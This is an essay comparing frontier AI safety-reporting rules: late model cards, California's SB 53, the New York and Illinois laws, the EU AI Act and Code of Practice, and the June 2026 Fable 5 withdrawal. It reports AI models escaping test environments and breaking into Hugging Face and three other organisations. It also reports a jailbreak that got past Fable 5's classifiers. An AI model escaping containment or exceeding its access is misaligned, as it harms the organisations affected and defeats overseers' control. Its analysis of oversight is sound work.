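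Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). It told TIME that the others included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it also said it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March, though TIME did not report exactly when. The British government's testers could therefore still influence Google's safeguards or its next model, but not the decision to release Gemini 2.5.

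Other testers have had more time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, records that the research group METR received OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its August 2025 release. METR had preliminary results six days before the launch. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, had eight days to test GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

If Google had published the longer card on 25 March, it would still have given nobody time to object before the release. But people could have used it in the following days:

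- **Users:** A business could have waited before connecting the model to sensitive systems, and security teams could have prepared for attackers with better tools.
- **Testers:** Independent researchers could have concentrated on hacking and checked Google's results before the model reached all its free users.
- **Officials:** UK AISI could have asked about Google's plan for safeguards and sought earlier access to the next version.

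The short card left out the hacking results, so it would have helped with almost none of this. The 34-day wait for those results therefore mattered more than the 22-day wait for the card.

Officials also had little power to act on what they learned, because the commitments were voluntary and no government could enforce them. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary at the time of the letter, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation. Google kept the model available throughout. It did publish more information, but the criticism may not have been the reason, since Google had promised the dangerous-capability report in its first model card.

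### Late and missing documents elsewhere

Google was not the only developer to publish late. The table uses the reporting by TIME and by Kahn and Nolan.

| Model | Release | First safety document |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2025 | 22 days later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 days later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned |
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | Within a day |
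| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by 29 August |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | Same day |

OpenAI published reports on time for some products, late for one and not at all for another, so its general ability to write them can't explain the differences. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no report because it was "not a frontier model", but advertised the model as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published safety results. OpenAI decided for itself whether its promise applied, as Google did with its "experimental" label.

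Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that Meta never released a technical report for the model. Because Llama 4's weights are open, Meta could not have recalled the model after a late report. In Stanford HAI's 2025 transparency index, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the French developer Mistral's fell from 55 to 18.

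The largest count of late documents covers Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had published safety results that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model. The companies may have tested other models privately, and the count presumably includes many that aren't frontier models. Even so, only nine of the 31 had results available at or before launch, so more than two-thirds got them late.

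Most new frontier models now come with some safety documents. In early September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models within about a week. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) found that most such releases came with some mix of test results, system cards and technical reports, but that developers often tested different things or ran the same test under different conditions. An overseer may therefore get the documents on time but need more time to compare them.

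Legal deadlines such as California's have probably helped. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published or updated their safety policies as US and EU deadlines approached. But some of these policies lacked numerical limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. It can also be hard to check whether a developer published on time. Google now collects its cards on one page, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, but for many models the page shows only the date of the latest update.

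### Changes made after release

A model card can also go out of date when the developer changes the model. In May 2025 Google released a revised Gemini 2.5 Pro and added it to the card. Google repeated some of the hacking tests on the revised model but relied on the March version's results for weapons, AI research and deception. It disclosed this, so readers could judge whether the older results still applied.

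*Silent Updates*, published in August 2026, examined whether outsiders can generally tell when a model has changed. Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall scored nine developers on 29 questions, such as whether they publish a log of changes and whether their safety reports identify the exact version tested. They used public documents, archived web pages and ordinary access to the models. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest at 23, and Meta scored lowest at 8.

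| What the developer does | Developers |
|---|---|
| Gives versions of its models dated or numbered names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes release notes or a change log | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Flags changes that affect safety in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version it tested | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model in use is the one it tested | 0 of 9 |

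Anthropic was the only developer that named the exact version, and it did so only partly, because some of its results came from other internal versions. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card used general names for the tested models, although OpenAI sold access to versions with specific dates, so someone using a dated version could not tell whether the safety results applied to it. None of the seven developers with a comparable chatbot disclosed which dated version it ran.

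A developer can affect safety without changing the underlying model, for example by loosening the filter that blocks dangerous answers or sending some questions to a cheaper model. Outsiders could test for such changes, but six of the nine developers had terms of service that banned or might discourage this. Better records are technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, gives each version a unique code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that nothing has changed.

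These scores measure how well developers document changes, not how often they make them in secret. One author did all the scoring, and the other checked the evidence for each score but did not score the developers independently. Small differences between developers therefore mean little, but the zeros are more reliable because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples.

Abraham and Bucknall propose that a large change in a model's abilities should trigger a full new evaluation. If a developer changed a filter or another surrounding component, it would only have to log a disclosure within a fixed period. Outsiders might then not learn that a filter had been weakened until people were already using the model with the weaker one. US arms law is stricter about upgrades, requiring 45 days' notice before delivery. A wait that long wouldn't suit every change to an AI model, because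 it would delay urgent safety fixes, but a developer could reasonably give notice before it weakens a safeguard.

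## Reports due on release day: California, New York and Illinois

Six months after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, California set a legal deadline for such reports in SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws let a developer publish its report as late as the day it releases the model. They forbid a delay like Google's, but they don't guarantee overseers any time to act before a release.

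### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places most duties on "large" developers, those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an older one. The basic report covers details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put all of this in a system card.

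A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might help someone make a biological weapon, or it might carry out a cyberattack itself without meaningful human supervision. The law sets no standard tests for these risks, so each developer chooses its own.

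Deployment means making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A free "experimental" release to the public, like Google's in 2025, would probably count. Internal use does not count. For internal use, a large developer only sends the state confidential summaries of its risk assessments.

California sets the same deadline, release day, for reports on hosted and open-weight models. A developer may publish its report weeks early, but if it waits until release day, the time an overseer has to act depends on the kind of model. Suppose an overseer needs 21 days to read the report and seek a change. If customers come to rely on a hosted model within nine days, the overseer will finish 12 days too late. An open-weight release can't be reversed after the first download, so if that happens on release day, the overseer will finish 21 days too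 late.

Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. If they materially change it, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain why they changed it. The text appears to let a developer relax a safeguard in its framework on 1 March, release a model under the relaxed safeguard on 5 March and publish the change on 31 March. The transparency report due on 5 March might reveal the change, but it need only summarise the steps the developer took to follow the framework.

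The framework must also explain how the developer decides whether it has modified a model enough to require a new transparency report. Developers therefore have some control over whether a deadline applies.

A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

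### What legislators removed from the bill

The 8 July version of the bill already allowed publication "before or concurrently with" deployment, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a July hearing. Legislators kept the phrase when they rewrote much of the bill in September. But the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the staff summary for the final Senate vote, described the duty as publishing "before deploying" a model. A senator who read only that summary could have thought the law guaranteed some notice before release.

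Other changes did affect what overseers would learn and when. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the bill's versions with the edits marked, shows these differences:

| Subject | Earlier version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| A model first reaches a danger threshold set by its developer | Report to the Attorney General within 15 days | No report |
| Developer loses control of a model | Report if it causes death, injury or property damage | Report if it causes death or injury |
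| Outside testers | Publish when and how fully they had access before release | Summarise how far they were involved |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| First late report, if the developer did not know it was breaking the law | No fine if published within 30 days of a warning | Fine of up to $1 million |

The rule on danger thresholds came closest in the bill to requiring advance notice. A developer may find during training or testing that a model has reached a threshold, well before release. If the developer discovered this 60 days before release, the Attorney General would have been told at least 45 days before release. The report would have been confidential and would not have given the state power to stop the release, but the state could have asked questions while the developer was still choosing its safeguards.

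The final law is stricter about late paperwork. The grace period would have let a developer publish after launch, wait for a warning and pay no penalty if it could pass off the first lapse as a mistake.

Legislators had first tried a much stronger approach. SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a frontier model and to assess its risks before deployment. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the Attorney General ask a court to block them. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that it could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest models. In its September analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch" and said legislators had narrowed it further to answer opponents' concerns.

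### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar course. The original bill required developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model and give them to the authorities, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the Act close to California's law.

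New York kept a much shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the Act. That office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It could perhaps use them to clarify vague terms such as a "substantially modified" model, which California largely leaves developers to define.

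Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The state was the first to require large developers to hire independent auditors, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Transparency report | By release day | By release day | By release day |
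| Incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |

The 72-hour rules could soon make California's deadline less important. A developer that must tell New York about an incident within three days gains little by waiting another 12 days to tell California, at least where both laws cover the same event. The earlier report may help overseers. If a hosted model has helped someone attack a computer network, officials can warn other targets and press the developer to restrict access. An early report is less useful for an open-weight model, because the developer can no longer restrict access to it.

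A transparency report contains the developer's own account of its tests, while an Illinois auditor can check whether the developer did what it promised. The developer must then post a redacted copy of the audit report online and send it to the emergency agency and the Attorney General, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. But audits are yearly, so the findings on a model released in January 2028 might not appear until late that year or the next. An audit can therefore influence later releases, but it will usually come too late to affect the one it examines.

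### Who can act on the documents

Anyone can read a transparency report, so customers can decide not to use the model and researchers can test the developer's claims. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, which apply to a large developer that publishes nothing, publishes late, makes a materially misleading statement or breaks its own framework. SB 53 does not itself authorize the state to delay or withdraw a model.

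The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and a public lawsuit might do more damage than the fine. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic report, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't.

New York and Illinois also rely on their attorneys general for enforcement. The law firm Davis Polk says New York's new office will also enforce some duties. Private citizens cannot sue under New York's Act, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. In Illinois, a first violation can cost a developer as much as $1 million, and each later one as much as $3 million, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

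California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports and may pass them to legislators, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. It cannot order a developer to change anything. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 1 January 2027, the office must send legislators and the governor a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. Unless officials share a report sooner, legislators might wait a year to hear of an incident and still not learn whose model was involved.

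Employees can also give California's Attorney General information before a release. SB 53 protects those who work on critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. But the protection excludes contractors, and the Attorney General would still need another law to stop the release.

Enforcement also takes staff. California's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, estimated in 2025 that it would need eight people and about $2 million a year, and said it could not cover the cost from its existing budget. Legislators later had incident reports sent to the Office of Emergency Services instead, which should have reduced the department's workload. In February 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*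 (2026).

### The first year in California

The first alleged violation of California's law involved a report that was published on time. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, with a system card in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have applied them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

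OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and it judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for that ability and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

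Outsiders learned how OpenAI interpreted its own safeguard rule only once the model was available. If OpenAI had published the card two weeks earlier, the Midas Project could have objected in time for OpenAI to add safeguards or rewrite the rule before launch. OpenAI could have ignored the objection, but it would have known that a complaint to the Attorney General was likely.

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. A court ruling would be useful even long after the release, because it could settle whether a developer may interpret an unclear promise in its own favour. If developers may do this, they will have a reason to write vague frameworks.

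The duty to follow a published framework is still a real change. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported that xAI violated its safety policy in 2025, soon after publishing it, by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. At the time, California could not fine a company under SB 53 for such a violation, but now it can.

In a more serious event in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI probably did not have to report this to California within 15 days, because of how the law defines an incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that anyone was hurt. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if they do so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that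 shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI would more likely have had to report the event under the earlier version of the bill, which included property damage.

Within weeks, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter, dated 3 August, telling it to preserve its records and asking it to stop testing models in that way until it could do so safely. They said OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. None of the 15 was from California, New York or Illinois, and they had no special AI reporting rule to rely on. They learned of the break-in from public reports and threatened legal action under general laws that many of them already enforce.

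### Evidence for the next law

Supporters of SB 53 see it mainly as a way for legislators to learn. In *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate AI too soon, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets developers, who have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better laws.

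A release-day deadline suits that purpose because legislators collecting evidence for next year's law lose little if a report arrives on launch day instead of a month before. The state does not need to approve each model, so a shortage of officials cannot hold up a release. Developers can include their latest test results, and the deadline gives them a reason to finish testing before launch.

Singer and colleagues defend SB 53, and two of them have ties to it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the state report that the law draws on and now works at Anthropic, and another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. But the group also says California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

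Verification is the weakest part in practice. A large developer chooses its tests, summarises its results and may redact details to protect trade secrets or security. It must keep the unredacted text for five years, which could help in a lawsuit, but nobody outside the company has to check it first. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 sets a very low "floor", because a company can choose its own safety plan and need only follow it and be honest about it.

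Learning from one generation of models before regulating the next also takes time. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and by July was testing a model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. California's first yearly summary of incidents is not due until 2027. The first reports may therefore describe models that developers have already replaced, but they could still show legislators which duties companies avoid or interpret loosely.

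Illinois's audits should make the evidence more reliable, but they won't give anyone time to object to a release. A waiting period would give overseers that time, but they couldn't check the claims they read without an audit or outside testing.

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen its rules. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to protect them with stronger security (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Monitoring could lead to earlier reports, because California's 15-day reporting period begins only when a developer discovers an incident. According to the attorneys general, OpenAI learned that its own models had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion. But unless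 California also widened its definition of an incident, a developer could detect a similar break-in immediately and still have no duty to report it.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost of the proposal could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the safeguards might be necessary. California could reduce that risk by limiting the new duties to large developers, as it already does with the safety framework.

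## The European rule: notice during training and a report at market entry

Under the three state laws, a developer can wait until release day to report on a new model. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify a regulator earlier, often while the model is still in training. That notice contains almost nothing about safety. The full safety report is due only when the model enters the EU market, under a voluntary code.

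The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises AI developers through its AI Office. The Act's strictest rules cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly what US laws call frontier models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, lists four duties for these developers: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. The Act states these duties broadly and sets few dates for them. Most of the dates come from the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. A developer may comply with the Act without following the Code,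 and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### One model's calendar

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code starts a training run on 1 March 2027, knowing that the run will pass the threshold. The developer plans to offer the model in the EU from 1 September. The table applies the legal deadline from the European Commission's *Article 52* page and the voluntary deadlines from the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

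| Latest date | What the developer does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | Notifies the Commission, within two weeks of knowing that the model will meet the threshold | Law |
| 12 April | Confirms its safety framework, within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before market entry | Voluntary |
| 19 April | Gives the AI Office the framework, within five business days | Voluntary |
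| 1 September | Gives the AI Office a Model Report, by the time the model enters the market | Voluntary |
| 22 September | Gives the AI Office the full Model Report, if it uses a permitted delay of 15 business days | Voluntary |
| 1 March 2028 | Updates the report after six months, if the model has changed and is still among its most capable | Voluntary |

The March notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold. The developer may add arguments that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The AI Office therefore learns 170 days before the model goes on sale that it exists, but not what it can do. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model as posing systemic risk once it finds out.

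The framework contains more about risk. The developer defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its existing models have reached. That estimate could give the AI Office months of warning. But a framework covers all of a developer's models, and companies such as OpenAI and Google already have one, so the April deadlines may give the AI Office no new information for their next model.

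The Model Report is the document an overseer would most want before a release. It explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and gives the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also describes how the developer expects to improve its models over the next six months, which gives some early notice of the next model.

A developer may deliver this report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. The developer must send an interim report without delay, but this only has to justify the release and describe any major changes in the wider risks. The test results could therefore arrive 21 days after launch, about as long as Google took to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

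The law is less specific than the Code. The developer must evaluate the model before it first enters the market, according to *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a summary by the law firm Steptoe. The AI Office can ask for the documentation, but a developer that has not signed the Code has not committed to sending a Model Report by release day.

Signatories also reassess a model before they release a deliberate change that could undermine their case for its safety. They then have five business days to send the AI Office the updated report. A developer could confirm the updated report on a Monday, release the change on Tuesday and send the report the following Monday.

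For serious incidents, the Code's deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Result of the incident | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 |

The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These categories are broader than California's. Under the Code, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would fall in the five-day category, if the EU rules cover models in testing at all.

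### What the public sees

The AI Office receives the framework and Model Report without redactions, unless a national security law requires them. The public may receive nothing, because signatories must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercial secrets from the summary, and the Code sets no date for publishing it. Signatories need not publish a summary for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one. On release day, Europeans may learn more about a new model from the report that California requires.

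The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, though Article 52 gives no deadline for adding a model and lets the Commission protect trade secrets.

Independent researchers get free access to test the most capable models once those models are on the market. A signatory normally can't hold back the researchers' findings for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. If a developer releases a model on 1 September and a researcher tells the developer about a flaw on 15 September, the flaw might not become public until late October.

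Because so few outsiders see the documents in time, oversight depends heavily on the AI Office. An independent scientific panel can send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the Office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could warn it about a model before release.

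### The Commission's powers

Developers have had to comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

The Commission can now require a developer to hand over documents and other information. If that information is insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of national representatives, as the European Commission's *Article 92* page explains. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the source code, the model's weights and every level of access the developer's own staff have. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging so that the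 company can't watch the tests.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

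Unlike the state laws, the regulation allows the Commission, in urgent cases, to prevent a model from entering the market if there is a risk of serious harm and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. That power took effect on 10 August 2026.

The Digital Omnibus did not postpone any of this. Legislators delayed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*), but enforcement of the model rules began on schedule. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no changes to Articles 52, 92 or 93. The proposal did add to the AI Office's work by making it the sole supervisor of AI systems whose developers also built the underlying model, as Christoph notes.

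### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The requests went to more than 30 companies, and the Commission confirmed them on 1 September, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

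Two of the Office's inquiries concern incidents from the summer, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, reports that the Office questioned both companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI break-in from a company blog post.

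A Commission spokesman warned on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says that by early December the AI Office was preparing its first formal cases, against those two companies, and might open them that month or in January. The cases would open about five months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

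They may also fail. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend. The Future of Life Institute reads the Act as covering developers only once they place a model on the EU market, and both incidents happened during the companies' own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell other models in Europe, but a court would have to decide whether that brings an unreleased model under the Act.

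### When the AI Office can still change a release

The AI Office has the best chance of influencing the imagined model between March and September, when the developer is still choosing its tests and safeguards and can change them relatively easily. The Office could ask in April what the developer plans to test and in July for early results. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls such talks a "first tool of choice" and says formal powers may follow if they are not enough. Because the talks are private, outsiders can't easily tell whether they have changed any release.

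Changes become harder to make on 1 September. If the Office needs 21 days to study the Model Report and seek a change, it will finish on 22 September, or on 13 October if the developer also uses the permitted delay. The Office can still restrict a hosted model then, but a recall would not reach the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

No general rule requires the developer to wait for the AI Office's decision before releasing a model. The Code's two-week period before market entry applies to the framework, but a developer that confirms a new framework 14 days before release can take up to a week to share it. That leaves the Office about seven days before release.

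The urgent power to block a release could make up for the missing waiting period, but to use it the Commission needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. Much of that evidence would be in the Model Report, which the developer need not send until release. To act in time, the AI Office would have to ask for test results or evaluate the model before then. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the office can evaluate models before release, though a company with nothing yet on the EU market might argue that the Act does not cover it.

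The AI Office also needs staff to ask questions early. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. That is barely one person for each company that received a request in August, although many of those companies do not make frontier models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit. They had assumed that only five to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk rules, and warned that the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. With so few staff, the Office probably has to choose which notices to follow up.

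### The developers' objections

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta is the most prominent developer that did not, according to Christoph. The Act still requires Meta to notify the Commission and assess its models, but Meta has not promised to deliver a Model Report by market entry. It has also released open-weight models such as Llama 4, for which a late report does the most damage. The Commission has said that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information, which gives them a reason to sign.

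Companies objected most visibly to the Code's content. CSIS reports that they complained the Code went beyond the Act by requiring outside evaluators, which the Act leaves optional. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired one of the drafting groups, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final text exempts a developer from using outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators.

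Analysts also disagree about how much the Code requires beyond what companies already do. CSIS cites an Oxford study that found many of the Code's measures already in companies' published policies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". Both could be right, since a company can publish a policy without carrying it out thoroughly.

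The March notice puts little burden on a developer planning a large training run, because it already knows roughly how much computing it will use. The AI Office must keep confidential information secret, and the Code treats plans for future models as subject to change. Testing is the larger burden, and the developer has to finish it before release whatever the reporting date.

An earlier deadline for the Model Report would burden developers more, because it could delay a launch. If a developer finishes its tests just before 1 September and the AI Office then gets 21 days to respond, the launch moves to 22 September. Three weeks could matter to a company whose rivals are releasing models in the same month. The Code puts more weight on avoiding that delay than on early review, and it allows late reports expressly to help models reach the market. Developers could give the Office more time without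 moving the launch by sending each test result as soon as it is ready, although the last results would still arrive late.

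## June 2026: one model withdrawn after release, another held back before it

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order that led the company to switch off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. Congress had passed no law for forcing such a withdrawal, and the European Commission did not gain the power to seek the withdrawal of a frontier model until 2 August. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at the US government's request.

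### Fable 5 from release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic thought the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to offer to everyone without restrictions. Through a programme called Glasswing, it gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted organisations that use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Fable 5, the public version, uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to detect and block dangerous hacking requests.

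The US government had early access to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company, who said that Anthropic had told officials about the planned release several times and that they had not objected.

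Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way to make Fable 5 do some security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was already due to speak to White House officials on 11 June about something else. When he mentioned the finding, they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had also told Anthropic. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

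| Date in 2026 (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
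| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

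Anthropic took less than five hours to remove Fable 5, which it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Only a model's host can do that. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, people could have kept using their copies.

### Two accounts of 12 June

Officials say they tried persuasion before imposing export controls. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes another official blaming the company's "recklessness".

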